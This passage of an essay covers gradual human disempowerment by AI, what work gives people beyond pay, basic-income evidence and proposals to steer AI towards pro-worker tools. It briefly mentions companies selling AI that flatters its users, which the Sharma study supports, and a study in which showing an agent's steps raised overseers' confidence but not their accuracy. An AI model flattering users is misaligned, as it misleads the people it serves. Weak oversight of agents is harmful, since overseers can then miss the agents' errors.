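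AI itself might protect people. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that most of the danger disappears if AI systems do what people want. People would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them as a skilled fund manager does. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Honest AI advisers would also warn political leaders and company heads that they were losing control, and these people would be few enough to make a deal with each other.

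Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit's main reply is to ask whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. He compares human leaders to the British king, who has almost no say in how the taxes collected in his name are spent.

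The example of the king shows that someone can keep a title long after losing the power that went with it, but not that this can happen without the loser noticing. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne when he tried to rule against Parliament.

Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to mean an AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that an AI could solve the problem if it could work out what humanity would want on reflection and carry it out, but that is a far higher standard.

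Whether people would choose honest advisers is also uncertain. Making the best case he can for the other side, Davidson imagines companies selling AI that flatters its users because they like it. The study by Sharma and colleagues gives this worry some support, because Claude users in it approved of potentially distorting conversations. Davidson replies that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this honesty may carry over to questions they cannot check.

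He is persuasive about people in power. It is hard to see why a president with a truthful and extremely capable adviser would gradually lose power, and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't describe in any detail how this would happen. But he also accepts that most people could lose their influence while company owners, executives and officials kept theirs. It makes little difference to the surveyor whether the people who no longer need her are still in control.

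Her own AI adviser could help her to organise, but good advice can't replace leverage. If labour brings in 5, even the best adviser might only persuade every worker to strike instead of half of them. The strike would then cost the government 5 instead of 2.5, and it would still save money by refusing to spend 10. An adviser might do more by helping her to vote well, bring a lawsuit or find allies, as long as elections and courts still worked.

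### Whether voters would act in time

Davidson also thinks that a slow problem gives people time to respond, and that they will understand it better once it has begun and have powerful AI to help. People would certainly notice mass unemployment. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* predicts that large job losses will cause unrest, as earlier economic upheavals often did.

Kulveit and colleagues have two replies. First, people may see no reason to object, since relative disempowerment could look like an economic boom. This is convincing for a country where incomes are rising, but not for one where millions have lost their jobs. Second, voters may object but still not act, because a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. The most powerful economies could then be those where people have the least influence, and limits would work only if several countries agreed to them.

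Dependence on AI would increase the cost, as in the benefits office without caseworkers. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that tested procedures for returning work to people would reduce that cost.

People's leverage therefore depends on when they act. In the strike table, voters who act while labour brings in 40 can back up their votes with a strong economic threat, but those who wait until it brings in 10 can't. Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on this problem until later, but by the time people understand it well, they may have little power to solve it. They could instead use the leverage they have now to win lasting rights, as the people who frightened 19th-century elites did.

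Voters may also support an authoritarian leader who promises to protect their jobs, since economic upheaval has often helped authoritarian movements. That leader might then abolish elections, which people could later have used to protect themselves.

### Resistance and conflict

Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out society. *Gradual Disempowerment*, he says, includes only feedback that makes things worse, and people in it slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks that in reality they would form movements, fight over the new technology and sometimes win. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

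People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, fear of AI could cause a political upheaval well before AI can do most jobs. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could be more disruptive than the technology itself.

Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures to replace people but do not estimate how strong these are compared with the resistance they would meet. Davidson makes a similar complaint and asks for concrete cases, such as what would lead an economy to stop producing food. The strength of these pressures matters a great deal because it determines whether voters could stop them with one law or no government could stop them at all.

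*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. In its account, people then lose the ability to do the work, can no longer challenge the results, and never recover their influence. The early steps are believable, and a benefits office that dismissed its caseworkers would be an example. The claim that people never recover their influence is much weaker, since an office can train new caseworkers if someone is willing to fund it through several years of poor service.

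Measurement would help more than another causal argument. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, how complex laws have become, and how much of the economy's income goes to AI rather than to labour or ordinary capital. If all of these rose steadily while elections and protests had less and less effect, that would support their account. Evidence that voters were still forcing governments to reverse course would support Jedlička's.

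Adding conflict makes the scenario more realistic, but the winner would still be uncertain. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s because they could see what was happening to them. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and the workers lost. Those soldiers could have refused to go, a protection that automated forces would remove.

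## What work gives people besides income

The textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s were protecting their wages, but many were also protecting a skilled trade that had taken years to learn. A state payment equal to their wages would have replaced only their income. Economists have paid much less attention to non-financial losses like these, and Susskind notes in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) that economic research on AI deals almost entirely with employment and earnings.

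"Meaningful work" can mean work that people find worthwhile or work that is in fact worthwhile. Most surveys measure the first. Some philosophers also consider the second, since a salesman can take great pride in selling a worthless medicine. AI could make useful work feel pointless, or leave people enjoying work that it has made useless.

### Four goods of work

In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four things work can give people besides pay: excellence, social contribution, community, and recognition. A nurse, for example, may become very good at calming frightened children, help patients recover, belong to a team, and have the respect of people who know how hard the job is.

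An amateur orchestra can also offer all four goods. But most adults spend so much of their time at work that if they miss these goods there, they have few chances to find them elsewhere. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that a fair society should care about who gets the goods of work as well as who gets the money. Their argument depends on long working hours. If AI freed everyone from work, more people would have time to find these goods elsewhere.

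Social contribution may be the hardest of the four to replace, because it depends on other people needing the help. A nurse can't help patients who no longer need her, whereas an orchestra can keep playing even when recordings are better. *What is Meaningful Work?* (De Schouwer, Deneus and Forti, 2025), which used data that followed American workers over time, found that having an effect on other people was the most effective route to meaning.

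### Marienthal

Marienthal was an Austrian village that depended on one textile mill, which closed around the end of 1929. The psychologist Marie Jahoda, with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, led a team that studied the village two years later. The men had more free time than ever but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men walked slowly down the main street, stopped often, and had trouble saying how they had spent the day. The women still had households to run and kept more of a routine.

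Jahoda later listed five things that a job provides besides pay. It structures the day, brings people into regular contact with others outside their family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status, and forces them to be active. Even a tedious job provides most of these, which helps explain how people can hate a job and still miss it. A man who packs boxes may never experience excellence, but he has to be at work at seven, and somebody notices if he isn't.

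The Marienthal study can't show how much of the damage came from losing work and how much from poverty. Relief payments were far below wages, and some families' payments had run out. If the mill had kept paying everyone in full, people might have used the library more than ever.

### A machine that nobody has bought

Marienthal's workers lost their jobs first, and then the other things work had given them. In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that AI could reverse this order, so that people lose some of those other things while they still have their jobs. He assumes that people care about producing something useful and also about the difference they personally make. If a machine can do their task, their work is just as useful, but they personally make less of a difference, even if nobody ever uses the machine.

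A simple version of the idea is

*m* = *a* × *V* + *b* × (*V* − *F*)

Here *m* is what the meaning of a job is worth to the worker, in dollars a day. *V* is the value of the work to other people, and *F* is the value she believes they would get without her (the "fallback"). *a* measures how much she cares about useful results, and *b* measures how much she cares about her own contribution to them.

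Suppose a translator translates a hospital's discharge instructions into Portuguese. Her work is worth $300 a day. Without her, patients would rely on their relatives' English, which would be worth $100 a day. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.25, the meaning of the job is worth (0.1 × $300) + (0.25 × $200) = $80 a day to her. She could earn $200 a day in a job that means nothing to her, so she would do this one for as little as $120.

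Then a software company demonstrates a program that produces translations worth $280. The hospital hasn't bought it, and she still does the same work for the same patients. But *F* has gone up to 280, so the meaning of the job falls to 30 + 5 = $35, and she now needs $165 to stay.

| Dollars a day | Before the demonstration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Value patients would get without her | 100 | 280 |
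| What the job's meaning is worth to her | 80 | 35 |
| Lowest pay she would accept | 120 | 165 |
| Most the hospital would pay for the program | 100 | 145 |

The last row is always $20 less than her pay because the program's translations are worth $20 less than hers. If the program costs $130 a day to run, the company couldn't have sold it at a profit before the demonstration raised her pay. Now it can charge up to $145 and make $15 a day. The hospital is $45 a day worse off than it was at the start, so the company and the hospital together are $30 a day poorer.

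An employer that developed the program for its own use would have to pay the higher wage itself, so it would have a reason to take the loss into account. A separate developer employs no translators, and its demonstration also reaches translators at hospitals that will never be its customers. If a thousand of them each lose $45 a day, the developer pays none of it. Gans calls this a "meaning externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction.

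Pay doesn't always adjust. If the translator already earns $180 under an old contract, she will stay and bear the whole $45 loss herself. Her job, pay and output stay the same, so labour statistics wouldn't show the loss.

The worker's sense of meaning depends on what she believes the fallback is. An exaggerated demonstration of a program can therefore harm her, even if a brilliant program she never hears about would not. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) reports that Gans counts lost meaning as a harm even when that meaning rested on a belief that a truthful demonstration would correct. That is debatable if the translator was wrong about her importance all along, but in the example she was right until the program was invented.

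A better objection is that most workers were already replaceable, yet people seem to find meaning in their work anyway. Any competent translator could have taken over from another, for example. But a human replacement has to leave other work, perhaps at a hospital that then has no translator, so each translator still adds to the total work that gets done. A program that anyone can copy cheaply removes that contribution. The size of the effect depends on *b*, which nobody has measured for real jobs.

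In an experiment reported in *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half believed a human professional had written them and half believed an AI had. The AI label slightly reduced the meaning people found in the task, by 0.07 standard deviations. It also made them 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, a relative fall of about 13%, mostly among the Dutch.

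This result only partly supports Gans. In his model, a good machine takes meaning away, but the participants thought the AI's slogans were worse. They were also judging slogans for a few minutes rather than doing their own jobs. In another experiment, which measured whether people carried on with a reading task, an AI label increased effort.

*Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combined surveys of workers with data on industrial robots in 20 European countries from 2005 to 2021. A doubling of robot use was associated with a 0.9% fall in how meaningful workers found their work, and with a fall in their sense of autonomy.

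### Which tasks people enjoy

AI's effect on how meaningful work feels also depends on which tasks it takes over. If it did the expense claims and left people the interesting parts, most jobs would improve. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) found that people most want to hand over the tasks they consider pointless, and think those tasks need less human oversight.

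*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's abilities may not match those wishes. The researchers asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks, each of which at least three of them knew well, on 33 questions about meaning, such as whether the task allowed freedom, made people happy or built relationships. They then had GPT-4o, a language model, imitate workers and rate 10,131 tasks. Among these, they compared 3,179 computer tasks that a patent-based index marked as likely to be exposed to AI with 2,349 that it didn't.

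The tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's first layout, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student through personal problems, scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection.

The differences are small. Ranjit and colleagues treated a gap of 0.1 points or more on a five-point scale as meaningful, although gaps within particular sectors were often much larger. The language model's ratings typically differed from an individual worker's by about 1.1 points, not much more than workers' ratings differed from one another. Errors of that size can cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a consistent bias wouldn't, and the model might be biased towards rating creative work as fun. When the researchers used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences remained.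 The difference in creativity disappeared, so the evidence about freedom and happiness is stronger.

"Exposed" also means only that AI could do the task or speed it up a lot. The art director might use AI to try twenty layouts and enjoy the day more, or might spend the day correcting layouts that someone else's software produced.

Outsiders can easily misjudge which tasks are worth keeping. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the usual reasons for building robots, cites research on craft workers who develop skill through routine. It also quotes Eric Hoffer, a philosopher who worked on the docks and rejected the assumption that brilliant people can't stand routine. Before automating work that seems dull, engineers should probably ask the people who do it whether they want to keep it.

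### Who would refuse to leave

One way to measure what a job is worth beyond its pay is to offer people the pay without the job. In *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs (2026) made this offer hypothetically to 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, in a survey in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the research.

In the survey, 7,106 employed people said whether they would give up their jobs for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, keeping benefits such as health insurance and pensions. The offer then rose in steps of ten percentage points. Slightly more than half would have accepted 80% or less, and about three quarters would have accepted 100% or less. One in five still refused at 120%. The refusal rate was similar for low earners (21%) and high earners (22%), and somewhat lower for blue-collar workers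 (17%) than for white-collar workers (21%).

Jacobs also sorted 6,224 of the workers by what they valued most about working. The median payments below include people who refused every offer.

| What they value most | Share of workers | Median payment needed, as a share of salary | What most would do with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work itself | 33% | 90% | Volunteer or care for others (57%) |
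| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | Leisure or travel (79%) |
| Community | 23% | 80% | Volunteer or care for others (51%) |
| Status | 17% | 70% | Start a business or find another job (55%) |

Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI takes people's jobs but might not make up for everything they lose. The refusals support his conclusion and suggest that this attachment to work isn't limited to professionals.

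In Jacobs's theory, the payment a person needs to leave a job is their salary plus the value of whatever the job offers, apart from money, that life without it would not. Someone who would leave for 80% of their salary therefore thinks that, money aside, life would be better without the job. About three quarters of workers would leave for their salary or less, although 81% of those surveyed were satisfied with their jobs, so people can evidently like a job and still prefer not to have it.

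These results have limitations. People who refused may have expected pay rises or doubted that any guarantee would last. In India, where the online sample was mostly graduates, nearly 29% refused, compared with 16% to 18% in the other countries. Jacobs usually counted people who rated pay and purpose equally highly under purpose, so 26% is a low estimate of the share who mainly value pay, though he got consistent results without that rule. After adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, he found that people who valued the work itself asked for only about two percentage points more than those who valued pay, or five to six if he included those who refused.

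Jacobs found that people who thought AI was likely to take their job would accept less money to leave it, and the difference was larger among those who valued the work itself or their colleagues than among those who valued pay. Gans's model predicts something like this, because workers give up less meaning when they leave a job that a machine could do. But pessimistic people might also both fear AI and accept lower offers, and Jacobs doesn't claim to know the direction of causation.

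The survey also asked about leaving work by choice while everyone else kept working. A person who takes the money can change her mind and look for another job, which she couldn't do if AI had taken most jobs.

### The pope and the unions

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), the pope's first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching), discusses AI within a Catholic tradition of thought about labour that goes back to *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development says the new letter presents a choice between building a civilisation on technology and progress alone and putting the dignity of the person at the centre, with technical progress as an instrument. The pope compares the first path to building the Tower of Babel and the second to rebuilding Jerusalem.

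John Paul II's *Laborem Exercens* (1981), the fullest account of work in this tradition, separates what work produces from what it does for the person doing it. He held that work gets its dignity from the human being who does it, so a street sweeper's work has as much dignity as a surgeon's, and that through work a person becomes "more a human being". On this view, a machine that produced everything people needed would not replace what they gain from working.

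*Laborem Exercens* also counts unpaid activities, such as raising children, as work. A Catholic who accepts this view could therefore accept the end of most paid employment if people still had real work to do, but would find it harder to accept a world in which machines also raised the children.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute is more concerned with jobs. In its supplementary statement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, it calls work "an essential element of human dignity" that must be central to any debate about AI policy. It rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and wants workers to help decide when and how companies develop and use the technology. It also asks for stronger bargaining rights, training designed around workers, and a voice for them in AI research. AFL-CIO's earlier *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the future the federation wants, in which new technology makes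 work safer and better and the jobs are good union jobs.

A union has an obvious interest in preserving jobs. Its claim linking dignity to work is also hard to accept literally, because many pensioners and disabled people don't work and have no less dignity. John Paul II avoids this problem by saying that dignity belongs first to the person. But the union's demand for a say doesn't depend on the claim, since even someone who thinks most jobs are miserable can agree that the people who do those jobs should help decide what happens to them.

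Many people share the preference for work. Time's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries in which 52% chose guaranteed jobs over guaranteed income. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a similar preference in American polls. The three quarters of Jacobs's workers who would take the money were answering a different question. A person can want to leave her own job and still want her country to have jobs for people who need them.

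### The case for a life without work

John Danaher, who teaches law at the University of Galway, thinks people should welcome the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that work is bad for many people and getting worse, because employers have too much power over their staff, hours and incomes are insecure, pay is very unequal, and work takes over people's free time. He thinks these faults are structural, so a worker can't usually escape them by finding a better employer. The economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent analysed a survey of about 100,000 workers in 47 countries and found that 8% considered their jobs socially useless and another 17% weren't sure.

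These are good reasons to improve work, but they justify abolishing it only if people can get its benefits elsewhere. Scripter explains that Danaher considers a world completely saturated with AI and draws on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, which connects a meaningful life with the good, the true and the beautiful. If AI is also better at relieving poverty, doing science and making art, people will lose the chance to contribute to these things in their spare time as well, a problem that optimistic accounts of a leisured future tend to miss. More than half of the people in Jacobs's survey who value the work itself would turn to volunteering or caring, but the fallback in Gans's equation would rise for a volunteer just as it did for the translator.

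Danaher's answer is games, in a very broad sense. He draws on Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but nobody thinks that makes golf pointless. In a world of games, people could still develop skill, make friends and win admiration, which would give them three of Gheaus and Herzog's four goods, but they would lose most of the fourth, social contribution.

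Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) separates the loss of paid jobs from a "deep" redundancy in which most other effort becomes unnecessary too. Shopping, tidying and exercising would have no practical point if machines could choose things to your taste and clean your house, and a pill could keep you fit. Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still be very good. People could have intense pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial purposes. Some purposes that aren't artificial might also remain, because they require a particular person. For example, a woman who promises her dying friend that she will finish the friend's quilt by hand can't have a machine do it for her.

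People sometimes choose effort they don't need. In *After Automation, Meaning Shines Brighter* (2026), Levenstrong describes the Camino de Santiago, a pilgrimage route across northern Spain. Fewer than a thousand people completed it in 1985. Several hundred thousand walked it last year, and most of them flew to the start. Levenstrong thinks that walking gained meaning when it stopped being the only way to get there. He admits that some practices die out, and the Camino is one that survived. Nearly all its walkers also go home after a few weeks, many of them to a job.

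Collier (2026), in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, expects that without work, relationships would give people structure, identity and meaning, as they did before industrialisation, and this worries her. Her test case is 18th-century aristocrats, who were rich and didn't need to work. It is easy to see why a shy person would share her worry. A good bookkeeper has a place in the world even if nobody finds him charming, but he might have none if standing depended entirely on being liked.

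Even if people in 2100 flourish without jobs, a man who loses his job at 55 in 2028 may not. He has spent thirty years getting good at one thing, and his friends are his coworkers, so it doesn't help him much that future generations will enjoy games. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, draws attention to the difficulties of the transition when discussing the common reply that people can find the benefits of work elsewhere.

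### Retirement, unemployment and free money

Unemployment makes people unhappy by more than the lost income can explain, but retirement mostly doesn't make people unhappy. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, followed Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their satisfaction with life rose noticeably, although their daily lives changed little. People who retired from a job showed no comparable change in satisfaction. This is probably because nobody expects pensioners to work, so those who had been unemployed no longer felt that they were failing at something.

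This is some of the best evidence for Danaher and Bostrom. If much of the pain of unemployment comes from falling short of a social norm, that pain should fade when the norm does. But the norm didn't fade in Marienthal within two years, even though nearly everyone there was out of work. Pensioners also believe they have earned their rest, a belief that people in a world without jobs would lack.

An experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh separated the effects of work and money more cleanly. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups. One received simple paid work, another received the same amount of money without working, and the third received neither. Work improved psychological well-being much more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. Because they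 were very poor, their willingness to work unpaid shows that work can matter a lot for reasons besides money. But they also had almost nothing else to do, so work may matter less to people with more money, more friends and other ways to spend their time.

Results from cash trials in rich countries are milder. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years from 2017, whether or not they looked for work. Recipients reported higher life satisfaction and less mental strain than other unemployed people, though many of those contacted didn't answer the survey. In a larger American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The first group worked a little over an hour less a week and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their stress and mental distress eased in the first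 year, but this improvement was gone by the second.

So moderate payments neither make people idle nor transform their lives. But these trials don't show what would happen in a world without work, because the payments were temporary, most were too small to live on, and the recipients lived among people with jobs.

People may need only a little work to get most of its benefits. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues studied about 70,000 British adults in *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), and found that one day of paid work a week was associated with as much benefit to mental health as a full-time job. Healthier people may find it easier to get work, which would exaggerate the benefit of having a job, but that wouldn't so easily explain why four more days made no difference. If the result is right, a country where AI did 80% of the work could in principle keep everyone in fairly good mental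 health by sharing out the remaining work.

### Jobs that exist for the person who holds them

Work can be shared out only if some is left. If machines could do everything better, a government could still create jobs because people like having them. Whether such a job could be meaningful depends on what the worker knows about it.

In *Man's search for meaning* (2008), Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec tested whether people do less work when they see the results destroyed. They paid students to build Lego figures, offering less for each successive one. Students built 10.6 figures on average when the finished ones collected on the desk, but 7.2 when the experimenter took each one apart in front of them while they built the next. The pay and the task were the same, so the students valued the figures more when they weren't destroyed in front of them, even though the figures were of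 no use to anyone.

In October 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a guaranteed job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme with a randomised trial of 62 people. Participants gained income and security, along with more of the benefits Jahoda had listed, including structure to their time, social contact and a sense of collective purpose. Their physical health did not change.

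The scheme created those jobs to help the people who took them, but the work was still of some use to the neighbours, and no machine was available to do it. Suppose instead that the benefits office from earlier kept a caseworker whose decisions nobody used, because the agents had already made better ones. Her job would still get her out of the house and give her colleagues. She might even become excellent at it, as a chess player does. But she couldn't contribute anything, and if her managers told her that she did, her pride in the work would depend on a lie she might discover at any time.

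Her position would be quite different if she decided some real claims by hand so that the office could still manage when the agents failed, or if claimants wanted to explain themselves to a person. The office would then be keeping her for its own benefit or theirs, even if an accountant thought her expensive. She could also be honest that her job was only a pastime and enjoy it anyway, as people enjoy golf without thinking that anyone needs them to play. But nobody would depend on her work. If the office closed her post, no claimant would notice, and she would keep it only as long as somebody was willing to pay for it.

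## Directing AI towards work that people still do

A caseworker isn't needed if nobody uses her decisions, even if she is still paid to make them. Some economists and computer scientists would instead change what engineers build, so that machines leave people with work that others need, an approach they call steering. The same research budget might produce software that replaces the caseworker or software that helps her settle harder claims. Taxes, public money and law all affect which one a company decides to make.

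Korinek calls progress labour-using if it raises wages and labour-saving if it lowers them. An invention that raised wages by 5% and profits by 20% would be labour-using, even though workers' share of income would fall.

### How much automation a planner would choose

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, imagine a planner who cares about workers but can't tax the owners of machines and give workers the money. All the planner can do is choose the technology. In the part of their model that deals with automation, output is

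*Y* = (*K* / *A*)^*A* × (*L* / (1 − *A*))^(1 − *A*)

Here *K* is the amount of machinery, *L* is the amount of labour, and *A* is the share of tasks that machines do. The machines' owners receive the share *A* of output and workers receive the rest. With 50 units each of machinery and labour, the formula gives these results:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
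|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 40% | 98.0 | 58.8 | 39.2 |
| 30% | 92.1 | 64.5 | 27.6 |
| 20% | 82.5 | 66.0 | 16.5 |
| 10% | 69.2 | 62.3 | 6.9 |

Competing firms would automate half the tasks, because that produces the most. Stopping at 40% lowers output by 2 and raises workers' income by nearly 9. Each further reduction in automation lowers output more and helps workers less, and reductions below about 22% lower workers' income too.

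A planner who could redistribute money would do better still. She could let firms automate half the tasks, then transfer 10 from owners to workers. Workers would then have 60 and owners 40, so both would be better off than at 40% automation. Real taxes and benefits lose some money to administration and avoidance. In this example, stopping at 40% automation becomes better once those losses exceed about 18% of the transfer.

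Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in a new version of *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering is worth more where safety nets work badly. They also find that as technology makes labour less valuable, the gains from steering grow at first, but past a certain point they shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy.

A tool that helps people work can still lower their pay. If an app lets a taxi driver make 50% more trips and competition then cuts fares by 40%, she earns 10% less. Korinek and Stiglitz think something like this happened with ride-hailing. A machine that takes over a task can raise pay, for example if quicker diagnosis leads patients to want more of their doctor's advice. So asking whether a product "augments" people isn't enough. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article by Korinek, lists four things to check: whether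 the product makes workers more productive or replaces them, how much of its value goes to labour, how much more customers buy when the price falls, and whether the affected workers are already well off.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do (*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, 2026, also National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 34854). They sort technologies into five kinds, using examples mostly from electrical work.

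| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter lets a technician do a test that used to need a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | Could rise or fall |
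| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians must learn to install | Rises | Rises |

They consider only the last kind unambiguously good for workers. It has been important in the past, since more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. But the new work doesn't always go to the people who need it. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree.

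One example comes from food delivery in China, where riders usually have to phone customers to get into buildings. Deaf and hard-of-hearing riders got worse reviews than hearing riders with similar experience. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot that turns their text into speech and the customer's speech into text, and the gap in reviews closed. There is less evidence for other tools. An assistant that Schneider Electric built for its engineers reportedly halved the time they spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on how it affected their wages.

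Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, says he doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" means and doubts that anyone does. AEI's *the mirage of pro worker ai via public policy* explains his main objection. Expertise pays well partly because few people have it. Air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, although both keep people from colliding. A technology that taught everyone to direct aircraft would empower millions of people but sharply lower the controllers' pay. Universal schooling had much the same effect on the few who could already read, so by this definition even schooling has mixed effects.

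Gans has found a weakness in the definition. Korinek and Stiglitz avoid it by counting gains and losses for each group and giving more weight to people with low incomes. A tool that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work could pass their test even if doctors earned less.

### Why companies and researchers favour replacement

Acemoglu and colleagues think incentives discourage firms from helping workers. Suppose a firm's specialists each produce 100 a day and can bargain for 60 of it because nobody else understands the process. Under a simpler process, interchangeable staff would each produce 90 and accept 40. The firm's profit per worker would rise from 40 to 50, although output would fall. Korinek and Stiglitz's model predicts this behaviour, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

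Developers have their own reasons to focus on automation. The leading AI companies know how to sell it to large businesses, and start-ups build whatever those AI companies might buy. Many researchers also regard AGI as the highest goal of their field.

*Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, October 2026) puts more of the blame on computer science itself. Gabriel Unger is an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan is the computer scientist who calls AI a "normal technology". They think the field's culture and university courses encourage a belief that AI has an internal logic leading to automation. Developers judge a system by its final output and rarely treat the steps in between as part of its performance. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, but on none of the sketches and revisions behind them, might produce a convincing new painting but couldn't guide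 a painter through making one.

Unger and Narayanan want researchers to build "white-box agents", which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that a person can step in partway through a task. To train such agents, developers need process traces, which are records of how people do a job from start to finish. Programming has plenty, because public code repositories store every revision. Law and medicine have nothing comparable. They ask us to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents produced finished programs that no engineer could read. Engineers would have nothing to correct or build on, and the agents would replace them instead of making them more capable. They think most other professions are heading towards this situation.

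Another of their research problems is speed. An AI that takes 20 minutes to answer each question can take on work for you, but you can't really have a conversation with it.

Showing people an agent's steps may not be enough to make their oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A new display of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In a hospital, a display that makes staff more confident but no more accurate could be worse than no display.

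Programming is also an awkward model for other professions. It has the most readable AI output and the best records of how the work was done, which may help engineers direct AI agents. Yet AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies such as Meta are already recording how people work in order to automate it. A law firm that recorded every draft and correction could use the records to train either an assistant for its lawyers or a replacement for them. Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers more control over such records, which would let the lawyers refuse to have them used to train a replacement, or charge for that use.

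### Taxing workers and machines equally

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies. They would concentrate on health care and education, bring AI experts into government, direct research grants, hold prize competitions, even out taxes, enforce antitrust law, give workers a voice, protect workers' expertise from copying, and loosen professional licensing. *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity* (Klinova, 2021) supports steering AI but describes it as difficult and largely untried, so there is little direct evidence of how well most of these policies would work.

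US firms pay much more tax when they hire someone than when they buy software or equipment to do the same work. Suppose a worker costs $75 plus $25 in tax, and a machine costs $85 plus $5 in tax. The firm buys the machine because it costs $90 in total, while the worker costs $100. But the machine uses $85 worth of resources, while the worker's time is worth $75. The firm saves $10 and the government loses $20 in tax, so the country as a whole is $10 worse off.

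If the government taxed both at 15, the worker would cost 90 and the machine 100, so the firm would keep the worker, but the machine would then get cheaper.

| Machine's cost before tax | Tax on worker | Tax on machine | Total for worker | Total for machine | Firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 25 | 5 | 100 | 90 | Machine |
| 85 | 15 | 15 | 90 | 100 | Worker |
| 60 | 15 | 15 | 90 | 75 | Machine |
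| 60 | 15 | 35 | 90 | 95 | Worker |

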